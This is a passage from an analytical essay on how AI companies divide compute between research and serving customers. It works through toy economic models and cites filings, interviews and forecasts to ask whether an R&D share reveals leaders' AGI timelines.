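Patel objected that Amodei was taking the 50% as given, and that a company expecting fast progress should devote more to research. Amodei replied that returns to training are roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of compute improves the model by about the same amount. Each doubling therefore takes twice as much compute as the last. He said that raising research spending from $50 billion to $70 billion would produce a model only 1.4 times as large, and that the extra $20 billion might be better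 spent on serving customers or hiring better engineers.

The same reasoning rules out very lopsided splits. A company that gives research 5% of its compute can double that by taking about a twentieth of what its customers use. At 95%, it can double its serving compute by taking about a twentieth from research. Amodei concluded that the research share should be neither 5% nor 95%, and chose 50% as a round number. (Anthropic's own R&D share in 2025 was about 60% on Epoch AI's figures.)

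At Amodei's figure of $3 of revenue for each dollar of serving compute, moving $20 billion of compute to research would cost the company $60 billion in revenue, provided it had customers for all of that compute. He said that compute was growing about threefold a year, and at that rate the company would have the same 1.4-fold increase in training compute about four months later without the move. So the move makes sense only if getting that increase four months sooner is worth $60 billion. It could be worth that to a company whose models are about to speed up its own research, but might not be if rivals will catch up within months.

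Amodei added that a company has a target for the split, but demand determines the actual split. If customers want only $30 billion of the compute in his example, research gets $70 billion and the company loses $10 billion. If they want $70 billion, research gets $30 billion and the profit rises to $110 billion. A company with a high R&D share may just have overestimated its sales.

Patel remarked that Amodei's worldview seemed compatible with the view that AI was about ten years from generating trillions of dollars. Amodei said this was not his view and he found it hard to imagine AI revenue staying below trillions until 2030. But his toy model doesn't include a date for AGI, so two people whose timelines differ by eight years could both accept it and choose the same split of compute.

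### Trading training for inference

In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (2024), Ege Erdil reached a similar result by a different route. He began by asking why training a large model took about as much compute as OpenAI used to generate tokens for a year. Sam Altman had said that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. A large model was trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and processing a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in use, so training took about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens.

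Erdil argued that a company can get the same quality of output in different ways. It can train a small model on far more text than usual, which takes more compute up front but less for every answer. Or it can train less and have the model do more work on each answer, for example by writing several attempts and picking the best. Epoch AI's later list of such techniques also includes distillation, which uses a large model's outputs to train a smaller one that needs less compute to run. Erdil relied on a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson, who estimated that each technique could cut training or inference compute by about a factor of ten while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. He rounded the two factors to be equal.

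Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If it uses ten times as much for training, it can serve the same customers equally well with a tenth of the inference, and its total falls from 101 units to 20. The saving shrinks as the two amounts get closer and disappears when they are equal.

The trade need not be even. Let *T* be training compute and *I* inference compute, and suppose that raising training by a factor of 10^β lets the company cut inference by a factor of 10^α. If it goes a fraction *t* of the way, its total compute is

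T × 10^(βt) + I × 10^(−αt)

If the company has already found the cheapest mix, a small change in *t* in either direction saves nothing. That requires βT = αI, so training's share of the total is

T ÷ (T + I) = α ÷ (α + β)

If tenfold more training compute cuts the inference compute needed tenfold, α equals β and training gets half the compute. If it cuts inference compute a hundredfold, training gets two thirds. One cost would be ten times the other only if α were about ten times β or a tenth of it, and Erdil found no evidence of trades that uneven.

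Some companies reason this way. Z.ai says in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) that inference now costs more than training, so the best choice shifts towards smaller models that train for longer.

The result assumes that leaders know roughly how much demand they will have, and that they can still use techniques that trade training compute against inference compute. Erdil thought the most likely reason for his conclusion to fail was that these techniques run out. A company that has already used all of them to reduce inference compute could still need far more compute for inference than for training.

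Another problem is that his training compute covers only the production of one model, while most R&D compute goes to experiments. If the rule applies only to final training runs, and these are about a tenth of R&D compute, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI in 2024, a company that followed it would use about 91% of its compute for R&D. The rule gives an even split between R&D and serving only if experiments grow in proportion to final runs. Some do, because researchers have to test larger models at larger scale, but experiments that lead to better training methods can improve many later models, not just one.

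The company Erdil models tries to serve customers as cheaply as possible at a given quality, which doesn't require any view about AGI. If his assumptions are roughly right, a company that never expected AGI would still spend about as much on training as on inference, so an even split would be weak evidence of either short or long timelines.

### A one-period model

Amodei's argument relies on diminishing returns to research, which alone would not stop a company that values research highly enough from giving it all its compute. Suppose each dollar of serving compute brings in $3, however many customers the company already has, and each doubling of research compute is worth a fixed amount. A company with $100 billion of compute should then split it evenly if a doubling is worth about $104 billion, and put it all into research if a doubling is worth twice that. Companies keep some compute for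 customers because serving also has diminishing returns. A company short of chips can serve the customers who pay most and turn away the rest, so the last customers it gives up are the most valuable.

The following model, which is only an illustration, includes diminishing returns to both uses. A company has a fixed stock of compute for one year. It gives a share *r* to R&D and the rest, 1−r, to customers, and its leaders choose *r* to maximise

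a·ln(1−r) + b·ln(r)

Here *ln* is the natural logarithm, which makes each doubling of compute in the same use worth the same amount. The weights *a* and *b* are how much the leaders care about a doubling of serving compute and of R&D compute. At the best *r*, moving a little compute to research gains exactly as much as it loses:

b ÷ r = a ÷ (1−r)

which gives

r = b ÷ (a+b)

Equal weights give an R&D share of one half. If *b* is three times *a*, the share is three quarters, and if it is nine times *a*, the share is 90%. The share never reaches 100%, because in this model the loss from giving up the last customers is greater than the gain from any amount of research. Total compute doesn't appear in the formula, so a company with ten times as many chips should choose the same share.

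A company loses little by choosing a split close to the best one. With equal weights, the best split gives research 50% of compute. Giving it 60% is as bad as splitting compute perfectly but having 2% less of it, and giving it 70% is as bad as having about 8% less. Leaders have little reason to argue over a few percentage points, which habit or a badly timed contract could easily decide. A research share of 60% is therefore consistent with a range of weights.

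### What an outsider can recover

Solving the formula for the ratio of the weights gives b ÷ a = r ÷ (1−r). An R&D share of 75% means the leaders behave as if *b* were three times *a*. The share doesn't show the size of either weight on its own, or why the leaders chose those weights.

The weight on research has at least two sources. Leaders may expect research to bring AGI soon, and they may expect customers to leave if the company doesn't keep replacing its models. The table splits *b* into these two parts for four imaginary companies.

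| Company | Weight on customers (*a*) | Part of *b* from keeping customers | Part of *b* from expecting AGI | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0 | 75% |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

Companies A and B give R&D the same share of their compute, although A's leaders expect AGI and B's don't. C's leaders expect AGI as strongly as A's do but care more about customers, perhaps because they think customers won during a shortage will stay. C's R&D share is no higher than that of D, whose leaders don't expect AGI.

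GPT-5 shows how quickly models lose their commercial value. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) write in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that it was OpenAI's main model from 7 August to 11 December 2025, and that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. They compare such models to rapidly depreciating infrastructure, because a company has to earn what it can from each one before a rival's model or its own next one replaces it.

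Competition can also affect what researchers do with their compute. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's smaller training run partly to commercial pressure. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and a larger run would have needed more time and experiments. Epoch AI is inferring this from outside OpenAI, but its explanation doesn't require any assumption about what OpenAI's leaders thought of AGI.

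Rapid replacement of models raises *b* if customers leave companies that fall behind, but it can also lower *b* because each new model has less time to earn back its cost. A company far enough behind might sensibly stop training and serve someone else's model.

A company that expects its market to grow quickly may spend more on a model than it expects to earn from it, even if it doesn't expect AGI. A defender of the original argument could cite OpenAI's spending on GPT-5 as a possible sign that the company expected something much bigger than chatbot revenue. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D in the four months before the release and made about $2 billion of gross profit (revenue minus the cost of serving) in the four months after. But the research probably also helped with later models, and investors in fast-growing companies often accept years of losses.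 Sevilla and colleagues give the example of Uber, which lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

If a high R&D share of compute signaled short AGI timelines, companies that do research for ordinary commercial reasons should have lower shares. MiniMax and Z.ai are useful comparisons because their stock-market documents separate R&D compute from the compute used to serve customers. The amounts come from Epoch AI's reading of those documents.

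| Company | Period | R&D compute | Serving compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

R&D compute was 45% of MiniMax's total spending, including salaries and marketing, and about 59% of Z.ai's. MiniMax's share may be a little too high, since Denain and Wu counted almost the same amount of R&D compute for twelve months as Epoch AI did for nine. If MiniMax spent evenly over the year and the twelve-month figure is right, its R&D share was about 74%.

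MiniMax and Z.ai both give commercial reasons for their research. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), MiniMax attributes the growth of its R&D expenses to training new versions of its models. Z.ai released six versions of its main model in about 11 months, and says that every sharp increase in its revenue came after its models had improved. Its average price for API access, which lets other companies' software use its models, roughly doubled in 2026 while usage grew more than fortyfold, as one would expect if better models bring in customers who pay more. But Z.ai has shares to sell, which gives it a reason to claim that research leads to revenue.

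MiniMax and Z.ai give investors similar formulas for their value. MiniMax multiplies "intelligence density" by the number of tokens it processes, and Z.ai multiplies the "upper bound of intelligence" by the number of tokens its customers use. If each factor grew in proportion to the compute behind it, the product would be largest when compute was split evenly between research and customers, as in the one-period model with equal weights. Neither company was close to an even split in 2025, probably because neither had enough customers to fill half its chips.

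Z.ai's next accounts support that explanation. They don't separate compute from other costs, but R&D expenses and cost of sales give a rough idea of the change.

| Company | First half of | R&D expenses | Cost of sales | R&D expenses as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 2025 | $124 million | $27 million | 82% |
| MiniMax | 2026 | $297 million | $96 million | 76% |
| Z.ai | 2025 | RMB 1,595 million | RMB 95 million | 94% |
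| Z.ai | 2026 | RMB 2,131 million | RMB 702 million | 75% |

Z.ai's fall came from growing demand. Revenue from its cloud service grew from RMB 29 million to RMB 825 million, and the company had to pay for the computing to meet that demand. Salaries don't account for the fall, because subtracting the company's entire pay bill from R&D expenses in both years still gives a drop from 92% to 70%.

Z.ai's R&D share fell by about 20 points over the same year, but there is no sign that its leaders became less hopeful about AGI. If anything, they sounded more confident. The 2026 announcement describes an early form of AI improving itself, with current models helping to build the software and training tasks for later ones. The same document lists the uncertainty of AGI as a risk, but companies put almost everything that could go wrong in such lists.

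A simple explanation for a high R&D share is that developing a model costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a million, while the cost of serving it rises with every user. A young company with few customers will therefore have a high R&D share whatever its leaders believe about AGI, and the share will fall as customers arrive. This makes MiniMax and Z.ai imperfect guides to much larger companies. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the two combined.

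Z.ai and MiniMax are not clear examples of companies indifferent to AGI. Z.ai calls itself a laboratory "driven by the faith in AGI" in its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under its earlier name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. MiniMax writes more about becoming a platform company, but it also expects AI to become a colleague-level partner in coding within a year. According to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*, neither company plans to make a profit for the foreseeable future. Their accounts show that a company can have a very high R&D share when it has few customers and wants more, but not what the share would be if nobody there hoped for AGI.

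### Alibaba

Alibaba's Qwen team, which develops the Chinese company's main family of models, seems to have had the opposite problem. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, its head, Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), said that "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute" (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). He said OpenAI, by contrast, put a huge amount of compute into research on its next generation of models. He thought total American compute might be 10 to 100 times China's.

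Lin gave no figures for his team's split, and someone who runs a research team has an obvious reason to say it needs more chips. But his explanation is plausible, because Qwen's work is closely tied to the customers of Alibaba's cloud business and US export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026) reports that he saw a less than 20% chance of any Chinese company overtaking leaders such as OpenAI through a fundamental breakthrough within three to five years.

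The one-period model misses this case, because its R&D share doesn't depend on how much compute the company has. Suppose instead that a company must first use an amount *D* of its total compute *C* to meet promises to customers, and divides only the rest by the formula. Its R&D share is then

r = b ÷ (a+b) × (1 − D ÷ C)

Suppose a company has promised customers 70 units of compute, and its leaders put three times as much weight on research as on customers, so they divide the remaining compute three to one in favor of research. If the company has 100 units, its R&D share is about 23%. If it has 1,000 units, the share is about 70%, even though the leaders' timelines and their promises to customers are the same.

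## Serving customers as a way to pay for later research

The one-period model covers a single year with a fixed stock of compute. Over several years, a company can use the money it earns from customers to rent more chips for its researchers. Premise 4 of the argument about beliefs understates this effect because it assumes that the company can survive without the revenue it gives up.

Amodei disputes that premise. He told Patel that companies don't use all their compute for training because, without revenue, "they couldn't raise money, they couldn't do compute deals", and so they couldn't buy more compute the next year. If he is right, leaders who expect AGI in a few years have a good reason to serve customers now.

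### When to switch to research

The following model is only an illustration. A company has an amount of compute *C* and gives a share *r* of it to R&D. The rest serves customers, whose money buys more compute, so each year *C* grows at the rate

g × (1 − r) × C

Here *g* is the rate at which the company's compute would grow if it used all of it for customers. Growth compounds continuously, so a company whose compute would grow fourfold in a year has a *g* of ln 4, or about 1.39. The leaders expect AGI at a date *T* and want to have done as much research as possible by then, measured in chip-years (one chip working for one year). They care about revenue only because it buys chips.

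Suppose there are *s* years left, and the company has to decide how to use one chip for the next day. If it gives the chip to researchers, it gets one chip-day of research. If it serves customers, the day's income pays for a small fraction of another chip, and that fraction can do *g × s* chip-days of research over the remaining *s* years. Serving is therefore better when *g × s* is more than 1, or when more than 1 ÷ *g* years are left. With much more time left, serving is better still, because the new chips can serve customers for a while and pay for further chips.

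So the company should use all its compute for customers until 1 ÷ *g* years before *T*, and then switch entirely to research.

| Yearly growth in compute if the company only serves customers | *g* | When to switch to research |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.39 | 9 months before AGI |
| 3 times | 1.10 | 11 months before AGI |
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 30 months before AGI |

If a company's leaders are certain that AGI is two years away, and its compute would grow fourfold a year while it served customers, it would get the most research done before AGI by serving customers for about 15 months and then doing only research for the last nine. Its compute would grow nearly sixfold in those 15 months, so it would get 4.2 chip-years of research for each chip it started with. If it did only research from the start, it would get 2.

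For most of those two years, the company's R&D share would be zero, the same as at a company whose leaders expect AGI in twenty years. An outsider who took this as a sign of long timelines would not discover the mistake until the last nine months, too late to be of much use.

A company with the same two-year timeline whose compute would grow only 1.5-fold a year should instead do nothing but research from the first day, because serving customers could not make up for the lost research in time. To infer a company's timeline from its R&D share, an outsider would also need to know how fast serving customers makes its compute grow.

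### Why real companies would switch gradually

No real company would give research none of its compute for 15 months and then all of it. The model produces this sudden switch because it counts every chip-year of research as equally useful, however many the company uses at once. A company that waited until the last nine months would run a huge number of experiments in parallel, and many would be less useful than the few it could have run earlier.

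Suppose instead that returns to research are logarithmic, as Amodei believes. A company with *s* years left moves 1% of its total compute from research to customers for a week. If research had a share *r*, researchers lose 1% ÷ *r* of their compute for that week. At a 50% share, for example, they lose 2%. In return, the company's total compute is slightly larger for all the remaining years, and so is the researchers' part of it. The loss and the gain balance when

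r = 1 ÷ (g × s)

The R&D share then rises steadily as AGI approaches and reaches 100% when 1 ÷ *g* years are left, which is when the sudden switch would have come. With fourfold growth, a company should give research 14% of its compute five years before AGI, 36% two years before and 72% one year before.

Research also brings in customers, which the model has so far left out. Patel told Amodei that a company that stopped training new AI models would make a profit for about two months and then lose its margins. Sevilla and colleagues point out that even an AI model that never earns back its development cost can demonstrate progress, which attracts customers and helps the company raise money for the next one. A company that cared only about growth would therefore still do a lot of research.

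To include this, suppose that compute grows fastest when the company divides it evenly, and not at all if it neglects either use entirely. One simple formula with this property is

growth rate = 4 × g × r × (1 − r)

An even split then gives a growth rate of *g*. The table shows the best R&D share under each set of assumptions, for a company whose compute can grow at most fourfold a year.

| Years until AGI | Every chip-year of research is equally useful | Research has logarithmic returns | Logarithmic returns, and research also brings in customers |
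|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 7% | 52% |
| 5 | 0% | 14% | 53% |
| 2 | 0% | 36% | 58% |
| 1 | 0% | 72% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 74% |

When research also brings in customers, the R&D share barely depends on the timeline until the last year or so. Moving AGI from ten years away to two raises the share by only 6 percentage points, which is less than the error in most estimates of how companies divide their compute. The 50% starting point comes from the formula I chose for illustration and isn't a prediction. A company that relied more on new models to attract customers would have a higher share throughout. The share would also depend more on the timeline if leaders thought the last few months of research before AGI mattered far more than the rest.

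Uncertainty about the date weakens the signal further. With logarithmic returns, a company that doesn't know when AGI will arrive should use the average number of years left as *s*. A chief executive who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in two years or in eight should therefore act as if it will certainly take five, and choose an R&D share of 14% instead of 36%. Amodei put about 50% on his hunch that a "country of geniuses" was one to three years away, and told Patel that he was at least 95% sure it would arrive within ten. If the later half of his forecast averages seven years, the whole forecast averages about four and a half, even though most people would describe his timeline as two.

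All these versions treat the date of AGI as fixed. But if a company's own research brings AGI closer (premise 2), its leaders have a reason to do more research early.

### Ordering chips before the money comes in

In the model, new chips arrive as soon as customers pay for them. In practice, a company orders them well in advance and can go bankrupt if it orders too many.

Amodei explained the problem to Patel using Anthropic's growth. Its annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing about tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build and reserve, so Anthropic would have to order the compute for that revenue well in advance. Amodei described an order of $1 trillion a year for five years, or $5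 trillion.

He said that if Anthropic placed that order and its revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold, it would be about $250 billion, a quarter of the yearly bill. Revenue would also fall far short if tenfold growth continued but arrived a year late. So he plans for revenue in the hundreds of billions and accepts that Anthropic may not be able to serve all its customers.

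Patel found this hard to reconcile with Amodei's timeline. He said that someone who expected a country of geniuses within three years should want the biggest data centre possible. Amodei replied that he was fairly confident about the technology but much less confident about how quickly it would earn money. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years after the geniuses arrived, or even five, though he doubted it would take that long. He gave the example of medicine, where AI might discover a cure quickly but people would still have to manufacture it, get it approved and deliver it to patients.

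Patel answered that the company wouldn't need to wait for customers, because if drug companies and banks didn't want the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on improving AI. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year would be much better than $300 billion. Patel said it would be if a competitor had bought $1 trillion, and Amodei replied that the competitor might go bankrupt first.

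Their disagreement depends on how soon AGI could earn enough money to cover its costs. If it could do so within months, ordering too much compute would be much less dangerous, and Amodei's caution would suggest that he didn't fully believe his own timeline. If it would take two or three years, his position is consistent, because a company could be right about when AGI will arrive and still go bankrupt before it benefits. His caution concerns how much compute to buy in total, so it doesn't explain why a company would give research a small share of what it has.

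But a company that orders compute cautiously is more likely to run short, and in Amodei's toy model a shortage reduces the compute left for research. Demand turned out to be high. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion by May 2026, well ahead of even tenfold annual growth. Axios reported in April that paying customers were facing outages and usage limits, and that Amodei had signalled he would rather lose some of them for a while than buy too much compute.

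OpenAI made a larger bet. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, the newsletter writer Kim quotes an April 2026 memo in which OpenAI told investors that it planned to have 30 gigawatts of compute by 2030 and estimated that Anthropic would have 7 to 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Kim concludes that OpenAI was right to bet big and that Anthropic's caution would probably hurt it. The memo was meant to impress investors, and the high demand of early 2026 doesn't show that a larger order would have been safe when Anthropic had to place it. But the comparison shows that two companies can behave very differently without disagreeing about AGI. Leaders who are more willing to risk bankruptcy will buy more compute, and will have more left for research if demand is lower than expected.

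### Borrowing against future customers

The growth model also assumes that customers pay for all new compute, but OpenAI's figures suggest that they don't. According to the memo that Kim quotes, OpenAI's compute tripled in 2024, from 0.2 to 0.6 gigawatts, and again in 2025. If OpenAI used half its compute for customers throughout, and they paid for all of that growth, the model implies that using all of it for customers would have made compute grow ninefold a year, which is hard to believe. Investors probably paid for much of the growth.

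Let *h* be the rate at which a company's compute would grow if it had no customers at all, because investors would still pay for more. If every chip-year of research is equally useful, the company should switch to research

ln(1 + h ÷ g) ÷ h

years before AGI. Suppose its compute grows fourfold a year in total while it serves customers. If customers account for all of that growth rate, the switch comes 9 months before AGI, as before. If investors account for half of it, the switch comes 12 months before, and if they account for nine tenths, 22 months before. A company that could raise all the money it needed without customers should do nothing but research.

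Premise 4 is therefore strongest for companies whose investors don't care whether they have customers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt connected with Anthropic's November 2025 plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion when it announced the plan, and lenders provided much of the debt in early 2026, before revenue jumped.

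Most of the debt, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A separate company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments go to the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits when more TPUs go into use, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. It then covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to about $29 billion.

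The other $4.5 billion has no such protection, and its lenders are repaid last. They charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part. The higher rate shows that lenders saw some risk in relying on Anthropic, but some were willing to take it.

The data centres for the chips use a similar arrangement. Companies building five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion. They will repay it with rent from Fluidstack, a cloud company that leases the sites to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the leading companies' compute in the near term.

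This evidence supports premise 4 less than it might seem to. The lenders expected Anthropic to make lease payments for five years, and its revenue had been growing tenfold a year when they decided, so they weren't funding research without customers. Broadcom also backed about 87% of the money for chips, and a company with worse prospects might not get that backing. Borrowing let Anthropic spend revenue from future customers early, but it still has to find those customers.

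Once the chips arrive, the payments limit how much of its compute a company can give to research. Suppose a company has to pay for all its compute out of revenue, and each dollar of serving compute brings in *m* dollars. Ignoring salaries and other costs, its R&D share can't be more than

1 − 1 ÷ m

In Amodei's toy model, each dollar spent on serving compute brings in $3 of revenue, so the limit is 67%. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI earned about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on serving compute during the four months when GPT-5 was its main model. That is $1.50 of revenue per dollar, which gives a limit of 33%. Investors have to pay for any research above the limit. A company that owed five years of lease payments also couldn't give all its compute to research for the last nine months before AGI, unless it had saved enough or its lenders were confident that AGI would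 arrive on time.

### Companies that do research without customers

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), operates without customers. It had raised $3 billion by November 2025. In July 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion more, according to a person briefed on the deal (Seetharaman, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*). The companies' announcement says the investment and access to new chips will let SSI increase its compute by an order of magnitude (NVIDIA, 2026). SSI expects to do this within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). That would be much faster growth than OpenAI's, though from a far smaller base, and without money from customers.

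Sutskever argued that SSI can compete in research partly because larger companies use some of their compute for inference. He told Patel that these companies also needed engineers and salespeople for their products, and that some of their research went into product features. He said this left them with resources for research much closer to what SSI had.

Patel objected that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that larger companies have to divide their research compute among many more projects. He also argued that testing a new idea doesn't take the largest computers. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the current boom in 2012, ran on two chips. The researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, used no more than 64 chips for any experiment.

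By Patel's figures, SSI's $3 billion spread over three years would still be about $1 billion a year, a fifth or a sixth of what OpenAI was spending on experiments. Serving no customers only halves the gap with a rival that splits its compute evenly between customers and research. Sutskever's stronger point is that a company with a different idea may need less compute to test it. But Patel noted that the transformer became important because others tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. He also accepted that building the best possible system takes far more compute than proving an idea. SSI made its deal with Nvidia when he thought its research was worth scaling up.

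Like SSI, Discovery Loop raised a large sum for research before it had much to sell. Jeff Dean, a former chief scientist at Google DeepMind, founded it with three colleagues in August 2026. By December it had raised $1.2 billion and had a team of 43, or about $28 million per person. Dean (2026) writes in *Our Seed Round* that the team already runs experiments on a scale comparable with much larger organisations, though he was also recruiting and gave no figures for compute.

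Thinking Machines Lab, another young company, had released only one product by March 2026, according to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026). It still reached an agreement with Nvidia to deploy at least one gigawatt of chips, for serving customers as well as for training, and Nvidia made what it called a significant investment in the company. Amodei estimated that a gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so the company will presumably need a great deal of outside money, many more customers or both.

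Investors will therefore pay for research at companies without customers, at least for well-known researchers during a boom. But chipmakers have their own reasons to invest. Gilead (2026), in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, suggests that SSI will probably return Nvidia's money by buying its chips, so Nvidia could benefit even if SSI never reached superintelligence. The amounts are also much smaller than those available to companies with customers. Nvidia's $5 billion is about a tenth of the debt that lenders provided for Anthropic's expansion.

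Investors may also lose patience. Gilead reports that some of SSI's investors were estimated to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product in August 2026. Sutskever had told Patel that SSI might change its plan if timelines turned out to be long. He also saw value in letting the world see powerful AI, which could lead a company to release products even if its leaders expected superintelligence soon.

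## Running models as AI researchers

SSI and Discovery Loop raised money for chips that their researchers would use. AI companies also use chips to do some of the researchers' work, by running their own models to write code, plan experiments, interpret results and write training data for the next model. Running models for the company's own work instead of for customers is called internal inference, and it counts as R&D compute when the work is making new models. OpenAI, which aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is using much more internal inference than it did a year ago. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems.

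### Why growing inference could fit either belief

Suppose a company uses 60 units of compute for training and experiments and 40 for serving customers. A year later its total is the same, but inference uses 55 units. If the extra 15 units went to customers, the R&D share fell from 60% to 45%, and an outsider might conclude that the company's leaders had become less hopeful about AGI. If they went to agents that write the researchers' code, the R&D share is still 60%. In both cases, a newspaper could correctly report that inference had overtaken training.

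A company close to automating research has a good reason to run more inference. While its models are poor researchers, chips are more useful for running experiments than for running agents. As the models improve, each chip that runs them does more research, and the company can add thousands of agents far faster than it can hire people. Its leaders might therefore move chips from training to inference because they expect AGI soon. Outsiders who assumed that the extra inference was for customers would conclude that the leaders don't expect AGI soon. They usually can't check, because the estimates of each developer's compute in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) combine R&D and inference.

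### How much internal inference the companies use

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day through coding agents, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the person at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' working time. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked.

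These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of OpenAI's compute the agents use. If use per person follows a lognormal distribution, a common shape for lopsided quantities such as incomes, the average is about $3,800 a day. If the research organisation has 2,000 people who work 250 days a year, their agents would use $1.9 billion of inference a year at outside prices. That would cost OpenAI about $1.3 billion if it earns $1.50 for each dollar it spends on serving compute. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, so the agents would account for 2% to 3% of that.

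The headcount is a guess, and a few very heavy users could raise the average a lot. The estimate also leaves out synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which probably use much more inference than the agents. But it suggests that researchers' agents still used too little compute in 2026 to explain a large rise in OpenAI's inference. That could change quickly, because if their use tripled twice more while total compute stayed the same, they would take more than 20% of it.

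OpenAI also reported that on 7 August it limited its Astra model to more secure research computers, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers allocated more to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. So nearly all of the chips stayed in research, although OpenAI was short of compute. Research teams seem to find uses for the chips they have, whatever the company's leaders believe about AGI.

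The best evidence from Anthropic is about the results of its internal inference rather than the amount. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal performance data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

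The estimate is uncertain. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the pace was 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. If METR is right, agents can speed up research a great deal while using a small part of a company's compute. A company could then get much closer to AGI without visibly changing the share of compute it uses for R&D.

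### The AI 2027 compute forecast

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates AI research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. In a supplement, *Compute Forecast*, Romeo Dean (2025) estimated how the leading company would divide its compute. The last row of the table below shows the R&D share calculated from Dean's figures, excluding monitoring (using models to check what other models are doing).

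| Use of compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 27% | 22% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
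| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| *R&D share* | *66%* | *69%* | *71%* | *79%* | *80%* | *81%* | *86%* |

The R&D share rises by only 5 percentage points between 2024 and 2026, although by then the imaginary company is about to automate its research. Most of the increase comes in 2027, when the company delays releasing its best models because they are so useful to its own researchers. Dean still expected the compute for customers to grow from about 75,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 2 million at the end of 2027, as the company's total grew from 250,000 to 15 million.

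In early 2027, synthetic data and AI researchers together overtake customers, with 33% of the compute to customers' 20%. But the AI researchers never get more than 6%. Dean kept their share low because running more of them would give the company plenty of research labour but too few chips for testing ideas. At the end of 2027, that 6% is enough to run about 600,000 copies of the company's models.

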